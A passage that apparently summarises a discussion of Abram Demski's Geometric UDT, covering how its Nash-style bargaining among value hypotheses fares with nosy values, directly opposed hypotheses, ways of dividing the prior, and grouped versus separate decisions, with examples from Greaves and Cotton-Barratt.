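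However, no single fair prior explains the choices in both examples, even though the honest prior is the same. In the original nosy example, the fallback is optimal only if puppies have a weight of exactly 10/19, or about 53 per cent. At that weight every policy in the table ties, so an ordinary updateless machine with the fair prior might still make rainbows everywhere unless the bargain breaks the tie. In the trading example, the weighted bargain's choice with an honest prior of 1 per cent on puppies is optimal only if puppies have a weight of about 27 per cent.

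*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves a more general result. It concerns an arbitrator who ranks the options by combining people's preferences and then picks the best. If the method of combining preferences meets the paper's rationality condition, the arbitrator will not always pick the Nash solution. Demski's claim that Geometric UDT is consistent with maximising expected utility therefore holds for one bargain over a complete policy, but not for a series of separate bargains.

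### Should the machine just make rainbows?

One commenter thought ordinary UDT gave the right answer to the nosy version. If people don't care which world the puppies or rainbows are in, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in, and it should make rainbows because they are easier to make. The commenter suggested that this seems wrong only because real people want a machine to follow a good process for working out their values. A machine built to do that wouldn't average over the possible results.

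Demski replied that if the 50–50 split is simply what people prefer, the machine should make rainbows. But the split may instead describe people's uncertainty about values they already have and can't yet state. In that case, Demski wants a guarantee that holds whatever those values are, much as a statistician might want a method that works whatever the true frequency in a population is. Without one, the machine might fill the universe with rainbows when people actually love puppies, which would be an avoidable catastrophe.

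The commenter asked whether assuming that both hypotheses are nosy removes this distinction. Demski came to partly agree. People with nosy values would be happy to impose them even on a version of themselves that wanted something else, so they have less reason to want a machine that adapts to whichever version exists.

Demski's main defence was that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. The scores support this only when Geometric UDT is compared with updating. If people value rainbows and are nosy, Geometric UDT gives them 100, while rainbows everywhere would give them 200. If they care only about their own world and value rainbows, they get 100 under either policy. If they value puppies instead, they get 90 under Geometric UDT and nothing under rainbows everywhere. So Geometric UDT is never worse than rainbows everywhere for people who aren't nosy,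 but it can be worse for the nosy people it was designed for.

The commenter is therefore right about people who are nosy and fully accept the prior. The case for the guarantee is stronger if people suspect that the prior is wrong. Demski thinks the problem can be restated as uncertainty about which prior is correct, by treating people's true values as a fact about the world. He adds that in updateless decision theory, a probability begins to look like a measure of how much the agent cares about a branch. Sacrificing the other world isn't a mistake if 99 per cent really expresses how much people care about rainbow world, but they have a reason to give something up for protection if that figure is a guess they might later reject.

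### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Geometric UDT has trouble with directly opposed hypotheses. Suppose the prior in the trading example also includes a hypothesis in which people hate puppies exactly as much as puppy-lovers like them. Any gain in value under one of these two hypotheses is an equal loss under the other, so an acceptable deal has to leave the value under both unchanged.

The machine could make such a deal by filling puppy world and two thirds of rainbow world with rainbows, and filling the rest with puppies. Puppy-lovers would still score 90, and the rainbow hypothesis would score about 367 instead of 100. But the two opposed hypotheses gain nothing, so the product is 267 × 0 × 0 = 0, and the formula ranks this better policy no higher than the fallback, which also gets zero. When a commenter asked whether one conflicting pair spoils everything, Demski agreed that it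 does.

Prior weights don't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A puppy-hating hypothesis with a weight of one in a million has the same effect as one with a weight of one half. The machine could solve this example by holding opposed hypotheses at their fallback scores and multiplying only the gains of the others. Demski expects that some improvement is possible.

Guaranteeing every hypothesis a minimum wouldn't help if each one had an exact opposite. No policy could then benefit one hypothesis without harming another, so the machine would have no reason to act differently from an updater. Demski expects such opposites to be common with machine learning, where the set of possible utility functions is often very broad. Cromwell's rule, which reserves zero probability for logical contradictions, also favors including opposites, since hating puppies is no more a contradiction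 than loving them.

Demski tentatively proposes seeking agreement only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes people's real values. The machine could then do better than it would by updating, but a hypothesis outside the coalition would lose its guarantee, even if it turned out to be true.

### How to divide the prior

The outcome of the bargain can also depend on what counts as a separate hypothesis. In the unweighted version of the trading example, the puppy-lovers score 270. If someone splits the rainbow hypothesis into 99 identical copies, its gain appears in the product 99 times, and the puppy-lovers' score falls to 97.2.

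The weighted version avoids this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that splitting a theory into identical copies and dividing its weight between them makes no difference, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). Changing the units of a hypothesis's utility doesn't affect the choice either, because it multiplies every product by the same amount. Ordinary UDT's choice does depend on those units. At even odds, it would switch from rainbows to puppies if a universe of puppies counted as 900 instead of 90.

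The weights don't determine which possibilities to group into one hypothesis. In Omega's original game, heads and tails could be two hypotheses. Paying then loses $100 under tails, and as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out, the heads hypothesis has no way to compensate for that loss, so the agent refuses. But if "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average under it and leaves no other hypothesis below its minimum, so the agent pays.

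A second game could make payment acceptable even if heads and tails are separate hypotheses. Suppose another predictor asks for $100 after heads and, after tails, gives $10,000 to agents that would have paid after heads. An agent that pays in both games gains $9,900 under either hypothesis.

Demski's 2024 essay also describes a case in which the agent pays on only some visits. The agent starts with $500, and Omega visits five times, always referring to the same coin. The fallback is to end up with nothing. The agent pays twice, which leaves it with $300 after tails and $20,500 after heads. The product of those amounts is 6.15 million, slightly more than the 6.1 million from paying three times. An updater would keep its $500 whichever way the coin landed. If that were the fallback instead, any payment would leave the agent worse off than the fallback after tails, so it would never pay.

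The outcome also depends on whether an agent bargains over its decisions separately or together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny divides her confidence equally between two moral theories. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The donation matters most under one theory, and not killing matters most under the other. If she applies the Nash bargaining solution to each decision separately, she tosses a coin both times, and with the example's numbers the expected score is 0 under each theory. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets the two die and gives to reducing extinction risk, and the score is 9 under each theory.

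Geometric UDT would in principle avoid this problem by bargaining over everything the agent might ever do. No real agent could do that calculation, and an agent that bargained over smaller groups of decisions would get results that depended on how they were grouped. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected value across moral theories. They think the strongest argument for bargaining is that it is somewhat better at keeping improbable theories with enormous stakes from determining every choice.
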